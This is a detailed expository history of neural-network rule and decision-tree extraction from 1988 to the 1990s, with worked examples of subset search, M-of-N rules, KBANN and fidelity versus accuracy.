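# Extracting rules and decision trees from neural networks: a history from 1988 to the 2010s and its influence

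## What it means to turn a trained network into rules or a tree

Rule extraction means rewriting a trained neural network as a set of if-then rules, or as a decision tree, so that people can read what the network has learned. Researchers published the first methods in 1988 and extracted the first trees in 1995. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) defined the task as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions.

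People who rely on a system's medical diagnoses want to know how it arrives at them, and rules or a tree can explain this. A network may also have learned a relationship in the data that no scientist had noticed, which is of little use while it exists only as a list of numbers. Other methods learn rules or trees directly from data, but Craven argues that networks predict better on some problems, and that extraction makes sense for those.

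### Units, weights and hidden layers

A neural network is a set of simple, connected units. A unit receives numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (its bias, or threshold term), and turns the total into a single output, its activation. Input units hold the facts of a case, for example 1 if a patient has chest pain and 0 if not. An output unit gives the class, say 1 for "disease". Any units in between are hidden units, usually arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the outputs match the known answers for a set of example cases as closely as possible.

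The simplest kind is the threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Networks more often use a smooth version, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−total)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the total is zero. Backpropagation, the usual training algorithm, needs this smoothness because it calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the network's error, and a hard step has no usable slope.

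A network without hidden units can separate two classes only with a straight boundary, so it cannot compute the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two hidden threshold units are enough to compute it. The first turns on when at least one input is true (x1 + x2 − 0.5 is above zero), and the second turns on when both are true (x1 + x2 − 1.5 is above zero). An output unit with weights 1 and −1 on these units and a threshold term of −0.5 then gives the right answer in all four cases.

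Even this toy network is hard to understand from its weights. Every weight leaving x1 is positive, yet turning x1 on switches the output on when x2 is off, and switches the output off when x2 is on. Whether x1 counts for or against the class depends on x2, and the hidden units encode that dependence. Real networks are also much larger. Those Craven trained to diagnose heart disease had 267 weights and biases on average, and those that recognised protein-coding stretches of DNA had 2,641. A concept meaningful to a doctor or a biologist often corresponds to a pattern of activation across many hidden units, while each of those units contributes to several concepts. So a reader who works out what one hidden unit responds to may still have no name for it.

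### One network in three forms

Craven's thesis has an example small enough to check by hand. It is a single threshold unit with five true-or-false inputs, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. The weights on x1 to x5 are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the threshold term is −9. So the output is 1 exactly when

6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9 > 0.

Craven rewrites this as three conjunctive rules, meaning if-then rules whose conditions must all hold:

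- if x1 and x2 and x3, then 1
- if x1 and x2 and not-x5, then 1
- if x1 and x3 and not-x5, then 1

A rule holds if, with the inputs it mentions fixed, the total stays above zero whatever values the other inputs take. Under the first rule the total is 6 + 4 + 4 − 9 = 5, and the only free input that can lower it is x5, which brings it down to 1. Under the second rule the total is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and the free inputs x3 and x4 can add anything from 0 to 4. The thesis gives the upper bound as 6, a small error, but only the lower bound matters here. The third rule works the same way as the second, because x2 and x3 have equal weights.

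The rules are also as general as they can be. Without not-x5, for example, the second rule would sometimes be wrong, because the total can fall to −3. Together, the three rules cover every case in which the output is 1. If x1 is false, the total is at most 4 + 4 − 9 = −1, so the output is never 1. If x1 is true, the output is 1 only when at least two of x2, x3 and not-x5 hold, and each pair has its own rule.

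A decision tree expresses the same function as a sequence of tests. A case starts at the root, each test sends it down one branch, and the leaf where it ends up gives the class. One tree for this unit tests x1 first, then x2, then x3, and x5 only where it still makes a difference. It has seven leaves:

| Path from root to leaf | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x1 false | −13 to −1 | 0 |
| x1 true, x2 true, x3 true | 1 or 5 | 1 |
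| x1 true, x2 true, x3 false, x5 false | 1 | 1 |
| x1 true, x2 true, x3 false, x5 true | −3 | 0 |
| x1 true, x2 false, x3 true, x5 false | 1 | 1 |
| x1 true, x2 false, x3 true, x5 true | −3 | 0 |
| x1 true, x2 false, x3 false | −7 or −3 | 0 |

*Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Al Iqbal, 2011) explains that any tree can be turned into rules, because each path is a conjunction of conditions that leads to a class. The paths here differ slightly from Craven's rules, since the third row of the table includes the condition "x3 false", which the matching rule omits. Paths in a tree never overlap, whereas a case with x1, x2 and x3 true and x5 false satisfies all three rules. To keep its paths from overlapping, the tree tests x3 and x5 on both sides of x2.

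The shortest form uses an M-of-N condition, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true. The whole unit becomes the rule "if x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not-x5}, then 1". When x1 is true and k of the three listed conditions hold, the total is 4k − 7, which is positive exactly when k is 2 or more.

Towell and Shavlik (1993) point out in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that an M-of-N condition means "and" when M = N and "or" when M = 1. Their example "3 of {B, C, D, not(E)}" replaces four conjunctive rules, and "5 of 10" would replace 252. The form suits a unit that adds up evidence, provided the weights come in groups of similar size. If the weights on x2 and x3 change from 4 and 4 to 5 and 3, then x1, x3 and not-x5 together give a total of exactly 0, which is no longer enough, so a plain count over the three conditions gives the wrong answer.

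### Measuring a copy

All three forms match the unit exactly. For larger networks an exact match usually takes far too many rules to read, so researchers accept an approximation and measure how good it is. Accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the extracted rules or tree give the same answer as the network. It is easy to run the two together, and they can come far apart. Suppose there are two classes and 100 test cases, and the network is right on 70 of them:

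| Extracted copy | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats every answer of the network, mistakes included | 70% | 100% |
| Right on all 100 cases | 100% | 70% |
| Wrong on 30 cases, none of them the network's own mistakes | 70% | 40% |

The last copy has the same accuracy as the network and is still a terrible description of it.

The effect is milder with real data. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) introduced TREPAN, a method for extracting decision trees. On one task, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), the networks were right on 90.6% of test cases and the extracted trees on 87.6%, but the trees agreed with the networks on only 85.7%, a measure called fidelity. With two classes, those figures imply that the tree was right in roughly two out of five disagreements. This helps anyone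 who wants accurate predictions, but every disagreement is an error for someone who wants to know what the network does.

Fidelity figures also need a baseline. Of the 32 possible inputs to Craven's five-input unit, 8 produce a 1. If all inputs are equally common, a "copy" that always outputs 0 has a fidelity of 75%, and the short rule "if x1 and x2, then 1" reaches 87.5%, with 4 of the 32 wrong. The rule's fidelity is lower if the inputs it gets wrong are more common in practice. For this reason Craven measures fidelity on real test cases that the extraction method has not seen. The result is a fair measure for similar data, but little evidence of fidelity on inputs unlike any in the data.

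Comprehensibility, how easily people understand the extracted model, is the hardest of the three to measure. Craven calls its measurement problematic and settles for size, on the view that a simpler description is better, other things being equal. For trees, the thesis counts the tests and the features mentioned in them, with an M-of-N test counting as N mentions. The seven-leaf tree has six tests and six mentions. A tree that tests x1 and then "2 of {x2, x3, not-x5}" has two tests and four mentions. Size isn't an arbitrary proxy, since Craven cites psychological studies in which people preferred simple concepts. But these counts are made without testing any readers, so they can't show whether a doctor finds one M-of-N test easier to follow than several plain ones.

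### Looking inside the network or questioning it

Methods differ in how much of the network they use. A decompositional method extracts rules for each hidden and output unit from its weights, then combines them. Craven illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. The first is on if x1 and x2 are true, the second if x2, x3 and x4 are true, and the third if x5 is true. The output unit is on if any hidden unit is on. Substituting the hidden units' rules into the output unit's rule gives a rule that uses only the inputs: the output is on if x1 and x2 are true, if x2, x3 and x4 are true, or if x5 is true.

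This treats every hidden unit as fully on or fully off. Towell and Shavlik state the assumption openly, and note that a slightly modified logistic function brings units close to it. When it fails, the rules can be wrong on many inputs. Suppose the five-input unit is a logistic hidden unit in a bigger network, and feeds an output unit with weight 10 and threshold term −8. If "on" meant exactly 1, the output unit's total would be 2 whenever the hidden unit was on, and the combined rules would give 1 for the same 8 inputs as before. But for six of those inputs the hidden total is 1, which produces an activation of only 0.73 and leaves the output unit's total at −0.7. Only the other two, with a hidden total of 5 and an activation of 0.99, make the output unit's total positive. The combined rules are therefore wrong on 6 of 32 inputs, although the rules for each unit looked fine separately.

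A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box. It presents inputs, records the class the network assigns to each, and learns rules or a tree from these examples. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, explicitly cast extraction as a learning problem of this kind. The approach makes no assumptions about hidden units and also works on other opaque models. Its weakness is that it may not be able to test every possible input. Five true-or-false inputs have only 32 combinations, but twenty have more than a million, so a method has to choose which combinations to test, and what it learns is generally an estimate.

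Both names come from the taxonomy that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), which also uses "eclectic" for hybrids. The boundaries between the categories are a bit unclear. Sebastian Thrun's method, for example, passes ranges of activation through the layers. Craven groups it with methods that link inputs directly to outputs, while *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) calls it eclectic.

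The word "local" has changed meaning since this period. Craven's thesis uses it for decompositional methods, because they work unit by unit, and uses "global" for methods that relate inputs to outputs directly. Today a "local" explanation covers a single case, such as why a model turned down a particular loan application. Nearly all the methods Craven calls local were meant to describe the whole network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues count only 3 of the 81 methods in their review as local in the modern sense.

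### Milestones, 1988 to 2018

| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Gallant: connectionist expert systems |
| 1988 | Saito and Nakano: rules from a medical diagnosis network |
| 1991 | Fu: rule learning by search |
| 1993 | Towell and Shavlik: MofN |
| 1994 | Craven and Shavlik: extraction by sampling and queries |
| 1995 | Craven and Shavlik: TREPAN |
| 1995 | Andrews and colleagues: survey and taxonomy |
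| 1996 | Craven: doctoral thesis |
| 1999 | Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws: ANN-DT |
| 2001 | Sato and Tsukimoto: CRED |
| 2008 | Setiono, Baesens and Mues: Re-RX |
| 2016 | Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen: DeepRED |
| 2017 | Frosst and Hinton: soft decision trees |
| 2018 | Wu and colleagues: tree regularization |

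## Rules for neural expert systems, 1988 to 1991

The researchers who first extracted rules from neural networks were building expert systems, programs that give advice in a narrow field such as medical diagnosis. A conventional expert system had a knowledge base of if-then rules and an inference engine, which applied the rules to a case and prompted the user for missing facts.

MYCIN, a well-known expert system, identified bacteria and recommended drugs. One of its rules was that if an organism was round and its Gram stain (a laboratory dye test) was negative, it was Neisseria, with a certainty of 0.8. Medical experts had supplied the rules, so explaining a decision mostly meant printing them. As Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, when MYCIN asked during a consultation whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the user could type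 WHY. The program then printed the rule it was trying to apply and listed the conditions it had already established. The user could type HOW about one of those conditions to see the rules used to establish it, or their own earlier answer.

Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, reports wide agreement that extracting rules from an expert and debugging them was the hardest and most expensive part of building an expert system. Gallant's example is an imaginary lemonade factory that makes its own water from hydrogen and oxygen. It has eight gauges, each of which gives a wrong reading between 5% and 25% of the time. An expert might start with the rule "if a hydrogen gauge signals a problem, conclude that there is a hydrogen problem". This leaves open whether the rule should require one hydrogen gauge or both, how certain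 the conclusion is, and what to conclude if the other six readings look normal.

A network can learn from examples instead. Gallant trained one on simulated faults in about a minute, and it gave the right diagnosis in roughly 810 out of 1,000 noisy cases. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right in 513. The network diagnosed a hydrogen problem when both hydrogen gauges read normal, provided the other readings fitted the pattern. Someone writing rules about hydrogen gauges could easily miss this sensible inference. But the network's knowledge was a table of integers, so there was no rule to print when a user typed WHY. A later patent, *Neural network having expert system functionality*, likewise states that explanation is easier in an expert system because its knowledge is explicit in the rules.

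### Justifying a single conclusion

Gallant, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, kept the inference engine and replaced the rules with a neural network. The resulting "connectionist expert system" was called MACIE (Matrix Controlled Inference Engine). A first version dates from 1985 and the standard account from 1988.

A useful expert system has to reason before it has all the facts. Gallant (1988), in *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, a patent on the method, codes true as 1, false as −1 and unknown as 0. For each unit, the program computes two numbers:

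- K is the unit's constant plus the weighted sum of its known inputs.
- U is the sum of the sizes of the weights on its unknown inputs, ignoring their signs.

The unknown inputs can't move the total by more than U in either direction. If the absolute value of K is greater than U, the conclusion is already certain, and the sign of K gives the answer. Otherwise, the program picks the conclusion that looks closest to being decided, finds the unknown input with the largest weight on it, and prompts the user for that fact.

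Gallant works through a small case with three competing conclusions, of which the one with the highest total wins:

| Conclusion | Constant | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 |

Suppose the user has entered only that V2 is true. The totals for G1, G2 and G3 are then 1, −3 and 4. G3 leads G2 by 7, and V1 and V3 together can change that gap by at most 2, so the program rules out G2. Next it asks for V3. If V3 is true, the totals become 6, −8 and 0. V1 can change G1's lead over G3 by only 1, so the program concludes G1 without asking about V1.

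Gallant finds it "amusing" that MACIE justified its conclusions with if-then rules although its knowledge base had none. Such rules can be derived from the network's arithmetic. V2 and V3 were enough to decide the case, so "if V2 and V3, then G1" is true of the network even though nobody wrote it as a rule.

A more general rule needs only V3. With V1 and V2 unknown, the totals are 4, −7 and −3, and no values of V1 and V2 can close the gap between the first total and either of the others. Both rules are correct answers for a user who asks why the program chose G1. But someone who wants to know what the network does in general needs the more general rule, along with the rules for every other case. Justifying one conclusion at a time, now called "local" explanation, doesn't supply them.

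MACIE also avoided the problem of nameless hidden units, because the designer could name the units between input and output in advance. In the patent's invented medical example, fever, weight and white cell count determine whether a patient has an "inflamed plethorus", and that diagnosis helps determine whether to prescribe a drug called cacamycin. A rule that mentions the inflamed plethorus is readable to anyone who knows the disease.

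### Testing a rule on the whole network

In *Medical diagnostic expert system based on PDP model*, Saito and Nakano (1988) trained a diagnosis network on data from 300 patients and looked for general rules that link symptoms directly to diseases. PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, a common name for neural-network research at the time. Towell and Shavlik explain that the rules left out the network's hidden units because Saito and Nakano had no existing theory from which to name them.

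Their method proposes a rule and then checks it by running the network twice, as Craven describes:

1. Set the inputs that the rule requires to be true to 1, and all others to 0. The network must give the disease.
2. Now also set the inputs that the rule requires to be false to 1. The network must no longer give the disease.

A network that follows the rule "if x1 and not-x2" diagnoses the disease when x1 is present without x2, but not when both are present.

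This test can accept rules that are too general. For example, a threshold unit that outputs 1 when 3·x1 − 2·x2 − 2·x3 − 2·x4 − 2 is above zero turns on only if x1 is true and the other three inputs are false. If the search allows at most two negated conditions, it may propose the rule "if x1 and not-x2 and not-x3, then 1". The rule passes because the total is 1 with x1 alone, which turns the unit on, and −3 with x2 and x3 added, which turns it off. But the rule is wrong for a patient with only x1 and x4, where the total is −1. The test misses this case because its first run sets every input not in the rule to 0.

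The first run is a fair test only if 0 is the worst case for all of those inputs, meaning that none of them can count against the disease. With 20 true-or-false inputs, a rule with three conditions applies to 2^17 = 131,072 combinations of values. The test checks only one of them, because the second run uses a combination to which the rule doesn't apply. In 1993 Gallant published a test that accepts only valid rules.

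Saito and Nakano also had to limit which rules they proposed, so they capped the number of positive and negated conditions and considered only combinations that occurred in the training data. If no patient had both x1 and x2, the search skipped every rule that required both. This saves a lot of work, but it doesn't examine how the network behaves on unusual patients, where a doctor might most want to check it.

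The rules Saito and Nakano extracted were still hard to read. Towell and Shavlik report that, with a limit of four conditions per rule, the method produced more than 400 rules for just one of the network's 23 outputs. They warn that it "may drown researchers in a sea of rules".

### Following the largest weights

Yoichi Hayashi, at Ibaraki University in Japan, found a way to produce far fewer rules. His paper *A Neural Expert System with Automated Extraction of Fuzzy If-Then Rules* (1990) built on Gallant's approach and applied it to liver and gallbladder disease. The data consisted of the sex and nine biochemical test results of 536 hospital patients, each with one of four disorders.

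The rules are "fuzzy", meaning their conditions and conclusions can hold to a degree. Three input units represent how abnormal a test result is. Only the first is on for a low degree of abnormality, the first two for a medium degree, and all three for a high degree. Each finished rule has a phrase such as "Very True" or "Possibly True" to show how certain its conclusion is, and each condition has a label such as "Very Important" or "Moderately Important".

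To build a rule, Hayashi's algorithm sets a single condition, such as a highly abnormal result on one test, and treats everything else as unknown. It then applies the same kind of comparison as MACIE, first to the hidden units and then to the output unit for a disease. If the known inputs outweigh the unknown ones, the conditions so far become the if-part of a rule. If they don't, the algorithm finds the largest undecided weight leading into the output unit. If that weight comes from a hidden unit, the algorithm traces it back to the input with the largest weight on that unit. It then gives this input the value that pushes the total further in its current direction.

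Hayashi's algorithm avoids most of the search. Each test can be absent from a rule or appear at one of three levels, and sex can be absent or take either value, so there are 3 × 4^9 = 786,432 possible if-parts for each disease. The algorithm has at most 29 starting points, one for each possible single condition. It follows one path from each, so it can miss valid rules that begin with a less obvious combination. It produced 48 rules, 12 that confirm a disease and 36 that exclude one.

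The network diagnosed all its training patients correctly, and 75.5% of 163 new ones, compared with 65.0% for linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method. (Hayashi gives the number of training patients as 373 in one place and 345 in another.) Hayashi also reports an accuracy of 87.7% for twelve of the extracted rules, but doesn't state which patients this figure covers. If it covers the new patients, the rules were 12 percentage points more accurate than the network. If it covers all 536, the rules were less accurate than the network, which diagnosed about 92% of them correctly. Hayashi didn't measure fidelity, which is how often the rules and the network agreed.

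### Searching the weights of one unit

LiMin Fu's *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991) introduced a more systematic method, the KT (Knowledgetron) algorithm, which extracts rules from trained networks with or without hidden layers. KT is decompositional, meaning it searches the weights of one unit at a time. Towell and Shavlik call this family of methods "subset" algorithms because they look for subsets of a unit's inputs whose weights guarantee that the unit turns on.

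The five-input unit from Craven's thesis shows how the search runs. Its weights on x1 to x5 are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and its threshold term is −9, so the positive weights have to add up to more than 9:

1. Try single inputs. The largest weight is 6, so none is enough.
2. Try pairs. x1 and x2 give 10, and so do x1 and x3. But x2 and x3 give only 8, which is too little.
3. Try all three, which give 14.
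4. For each set that passed, check whether negative weights could turn the unit off again. The two pairs exceed 9 by only 1, and x5 can take away 4, so both rules need the extra condition not-x5. The set of three exceeds 9 by 5, which x5 can't cancel, so it needs nothing more.
5. Delete any rule that a more general rule already covers. There are none here.

The result is the same three rules that Craven gives. The search has to continue to step 3 even though two pairs have already passed, because the larger set removes the need for not-x5.

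These are confirming rules, which conclude that a case belongs to the class. KT also finds disconfirming rules, which conclude that it doesn't. For this unit, they are the sets of conditions that keep the total at or below zero whatever the other inputs are:

- if not-x1, then 0
- if not-x2 and not-x3, then 0
- if not-x2 and x5, then 0
- if not-x3 and x5, then 0

Disconfirming rules are useful if the confirming rules are incomplete. Without disconfirming rules, a case that matches no rule could be one the network rejects or one whose confirming rule the search missed. Hayashi's excluding rules serve the same purpose.

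Fu reports successfully testing KT on a network that uses infrared sensor readings to detect wind shear, a sudden change in wind that endangers aircraft. Fu's follow-up, *Rule generation from neural networks* (1994), added a formal proof that the algorithm is sound. Fu also found that rules from the network performed better than a decision-tree approach on noisy data.

### How the number of candidates grows

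A conjunctive rule can require each of n true-or-false inputs to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. This makes 3^n possible if-parts, counting the empty one, or about 3.5 billion with 20 inputs.

Fu's unit-by-unit approach greatly reduces this number. An input with a positive weight can only push a unit towards 1, so a rule for turning the unit on never has to require that input to be false. The reverse holds for negative weights. Each input then has two options, which leaves 2^n candidates. This reduction doesn't work for a whole network with hidden units, where an input can count for a class in one case and against it in another. Saito and Nakano's rules run directly from inputs to outputs, so the larger number applies to them.

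Limiting the number of conditions in a rule reduces both counts further. If a rule can have at most k conditions, the number of candidates is the sum of C(n, i)·2^i for i from 0 to k, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. The factor 2^i disappears once the signs of the weights fix the direction of each condition.

| Inputs | All rules, 3^n | All rules, signs known, 2^n | Up to three conditions | Up to three conditions, signs known |
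|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 131 | 26 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 1,161 | 176 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 1,048,576 | 9,921 | 1,351 |
| 50 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 161,801 | 20,876 |

Sorting the inputs by weight helps too. If x1 has the largest weight and isn't enough by itself, no other single input is enough either, so the search can skip the rest. Craven cites a 1994 result by Sethi and Yoo that the number of candidates still grows exponentially, roughly like 2^n·√(2/(πn)). For 20 inputs this is about 187,000, less than a fifth of 2^20.

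So researchers limited the length of rules, but a limit can exclude the rules that matter. All three confirming rules of the five-input unit have three conditions. With a limit of two, the search finds none of them, and the extracted rule set gives 0 for every input. It still has a fidelity of 75%, so it might not be clear from the score alone that the search found no confirming rules.

Rule extraction works worst on units that add up many small pieces of evidence. If a unit turns on when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are true, every valid rule has at least ten conditions, so a search limited to nine conditions finds none. Raising the limit to ten isn't much better, because the unit has 184,756 different rules with ten conditions. All of them are necessary, so a faster search would not reduce their number.

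Towell and Shavlik add that a limit that works in one field may fail in another. Judging by existing biological rules, even the lowest safe limit for one of their DNA problems could require examining more than 100,000 sets of inputs. Their version of the subset search limits the number of rules instead of their length. They used it mainly for comparison with MofN, their method for finding M-of-N conditions.

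### Units that are only partly on

The subset search assumes that every hidden unit is fully on or fully off. As Towell and Shavlik explain, each connection then carries either its full weight or nothing, so the search only has to add up weights. When the assumption fails, the combined rules can be wrong, as they were on 6 of 32 inputs when the five-input unit fed an output unit.

Fu's remedy was a steeper logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s·total)), which approaches a hard step as s increases. With s = 5, a total of 1 gives an activation of 0.993, instead of 0.73 with the ordinary s = 1. In the earlier example, this raises the output unit's total on the six problem inputs from −0.7 to 1.9, and the rules become correct on all 32 inputs.

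But the network has changed, not the rules, and it now gives a different class for those six inputs. Making units steeper after training can therefore improve fidelity by altering the network that the rules were meant to describe. Using steep units during training avoids this, but makes training harder because backpropagation relies on the slope of the function. At a total of 2, the slope is about 0.1 with s = 1 but only 0.0002 with s = 5, so training barely corrects a steep unit that is firmly on when it should be off.

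Gallant and Hayashi didn't need the assumption because their units could only output true, false or unknown, but this limited what they could train. Gallant's lemonade network had no hidden units. Hayashi's had a hidden layer, but the weights into it were random integers between −10 and 10 that stayed fixed during training.

The assumption can also fail when no unit's activation is close to the middle of its range. If five hidden units each have an activation of 0.2 and a weight of 3 to the output unit, the rules count all five as off. Together, though, they add 3 to the output unit's total input, which may be enough to turn it on. Craven notes that hidden units in trained networks often have such graded values.

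Output units also cause trouble when there are more than two classes. The class with the highest output is usually chosen, whether or not its unit is "on". If three diseases have outputs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the network gives the first disease, but rules that require an output unit to be on give no diagnosis. With outputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the rules give two. Saito and Nakano's test doesn't have this problem, because it uses the class the network gives.

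## Putting rules into networks and taking better ones out, 1991 to 1995

Subset search produced too many rules, and the hidden units in those rules had no names unless a designer supplied them. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, tackled both problems by starting from rules people already had. Their method is a three-step loop. A program called KBANN converts a set of imperfect rules into a neural network, ordinary training on examples corrects the network, and an extraction algorithm called MofN converts the trained network back into rules.

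The loop suits fields such as molecular biology, where textbook rules are roughly right but too crude to classify real cases. Training can correct such a rule gradually by adjusting its weights, whereas a program that edits rules directly has to add or delete a whole condition.

### Turning rules into a network

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate KBANN with four rules:

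- if B and C, then A
- if not-H, then B
- if not-F and G, then B
- if I and J, then C

F to J are inputs, A is the output unit, and B and C are hidden units. Two rules lead to B, so KBANN adds a hidden unit for each rule, and B turns on if either of those units is on.

Links that correspond to a condition start with large weights, which Craven gives as about 4 for a condition that must be true and −4 for one that must be false. For instance, the links from I and J to C each have a weight of 4. With a threshold of 6, C turns on when both are true (a total of 8) but not when only one is (4). KBANN also adds links with weights near zero, so that training can add conditions the rules left out. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

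Each hidden unit has a name taken from the rules. The names remain useful only if training doesn't change what the units respond to. Towell and Shavlik found that the units' meanings were usually stable, but they listed large shifts in meaning among the method's limitations.

In *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, Shavlik (1994) reports that several groups found such knowledge-based networks trained faster than ordinary ones and classified new cases better. Shavlik's explanation is that the starting rules direct training towards the relevant inputs and useful intermediate conclusions.

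### The six steps of MofN

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rules from subset search often amounted to a few M-of-N conditions written out at length. MofN looks for those conditions directly. It treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable, so it only has to count how many are true.

Their example is a unit Z with seven inputs, which turns on when its weighted sum exceeds 10.9:

| Input | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
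|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

1. **Cluster.** Each weight starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest clusters until none are within 0.25 of each other. This leaves {A, C, F} and {B, D, E, G}.
2. **Average.** Every weight becomes the average of its cluster, which is 6.1 for the first and 1.1 for the second.
3. **Eliminate.** The four small weights add up to at most 4.4. With one large weight the total is 10.5, still too low, and two large weights give 12.2 without any help. The small weights never make a difference, so the algorithm drops them.
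4. **Re-fit thresholds.** The first three steps can change when a unit turns on. The algorithm therefore freezes the weights and retrains only the thresholds, using a steep logistic function. Unit Z doesn't need this step.
5. **Write the rule.** If 6.1 × (the number of A, C and F that are true) > 10.9, then Z.
6. **Simplify.** If at least 2 of {A, C, F}, then Z.

If Z is a threshold unit, the final rule matches the original weights on all 128 possible inputs. Real units rarely allow such an exact match. When the arithmetic in step 3 doesn't eliminate a cluster, the algorithm goes through the training examples and sets the cluster's input to zero in each. It keeps the cluster only if this switches the unit on or off in at least one example. The clusters it keeps therefore depend on the training data as well as on the weights.

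Step 6 can also produce several rules for one unit. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that turns on when 5.1 × (the number true in {B, C, D, E}) + 3.5 × (the number true in {X, Y, Z}) exceeds 10. This condition becomes three rules: at least 2 of the first group, or 1 of the first and 2 of the second, or all of X, Y and Z. If a unit would need more than five rules, MofN leaves the weighted sum as it is.

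MofN also avoids the exponential growth of subset search. Towell and Shavlik estimate that MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links into a unit.

### Promoters and splice junctions

They tested the loop on two problems involving DNA sequences, which are strings of the letters A, C, G and T. The first was recognising promoters, using 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The network had four input units per position. The starting rules, taken from the biological literature, required certain patterns at two contact sites, about 10 and 35 letters before the start of the gene, and further patterns thought to give the DNA a suitable twist.

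These rules classified none of the 106 sequences as promoters, so they were right half the time. They failed because they required every letter of a pattern to match. Towell and Shavlik put the probability of each of three letters in the minus-10 pattern at about 0.85. If the letters vary independently, all three match in only 61% of promoters, but at least two match in 94%. An M-of-N condition allows for this variation because it requires only some of the letters to match.

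The second problem was recognising splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches of DNA that a cell removes when making a protein. A 60-letter sequence could have the start of such a stretch at its centre, the end of one, or neither. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 of the 3,190 examples to save computing time. The 21 textbook rules classified 61% correctly, largely because they labelled most sequences "neither".

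They divided the examples into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, rotated through all ten, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. MofN had four rivals:

- SUBSET, their own version of subset search, which worked on the same networks.
- C4.5, a widely used program that learns decision trees from examples alone and converts them into rules.
- LINUS, which gives C4.5 the conclusions of the starting rules as extra inputs.
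- EITHER, which edits the starting rules directly. It can't handle negated conditions, so it has results only for promoters, and Towell and Shavlik took these from an existing thesis.

On promoters, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate than those from all four rival methods, and not significantly less accurate than the networks. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5, LINUS and the networks did not differ significantly in accuracy, and SUBSET was much worse. Training a network and extracting rules from it therefore gave clearly better rules on one of the two problems. Towell and Shavlik suggest that promoters suit M-of-N rules because a protein binds to the DNA if enough of several possible bonds form. They acknowledge that their method may be unusually well suited to this kind of data.

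### Where the rules and the network disagreed

Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples, and separated the cases the network got right from those it got wrong:

| Task | Method | Overall agreement | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
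| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |

(The 99% is presumably a matter of rounding, since an overall figure must lie between the two beside it.)

The overall scores look good because the networks made few mistakes on these examples. The rules reproduced those mistakes poorly, which matters a lot to anyone reading the rules to find out where a network goes wrong.

The splice-junction figures imply that the network was wrong on roughly 3% of its training examples, or about 30 in every 1,000. The MofN rules would reproduce about 9 of those 30 errors and give a wrong answer on about 49 examples that the network gets right. A reader who spotted a faulty rule would therefore usually have found an error introduced by the extraction, not one made by the network.

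Comparing the two models' predictions could be more useful than reading the rules. In the same example, the predictions differ on about 70 cases. The network is wrong on 21 of those, or 30%, which is ten times its usual error rate. If this also held for new data, looking for cases where the predictions differ would be a reasonable way to choose which ones a person should check.

The method helps explain the pattern, because two of its steps can correct the network's errors instead of reproducing them. MofN removes small weights, and Towell and Shavlik attribute most differences between the rules and the network to many small weights acting together. MofN also retrains the thresholds with ordinary backpropagation, which fits them to the correct answers rather than to the original network's answers.

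Towell and Shavlik saw this as an advantage, because they wanted accurate rules. They argued that extraction reduces overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its training data. In earlier tests the promoter rules had been more accurate than the networks. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved and the rules stayed about as accurate as before.

### Reading the refined rules

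SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN's rule sets had fewer rules than the textbook sets and about as many conditions. These counts somewhat understate the number of rules, because Towell and Shavlik made them before the simplifying step, which can split one rule into several.

The individual rules are hard to read. Under one of them, the minus-10 site is present if 3.8 × (matches to one pattern) + 3.0 × (matches to a second) − 3.0 × (matches to a third) exceeds 10. Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky" but far clearer than the network's 3,000 links, and similar to the weight tables biologists already used.

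The rules did contain a finding about biology, since they no longer included the conditions on the twist of the DNA. EITHER also dropped these conditions and LINUS seldom used them, so their absence probably reflects the data rather than a quirk of MofN.

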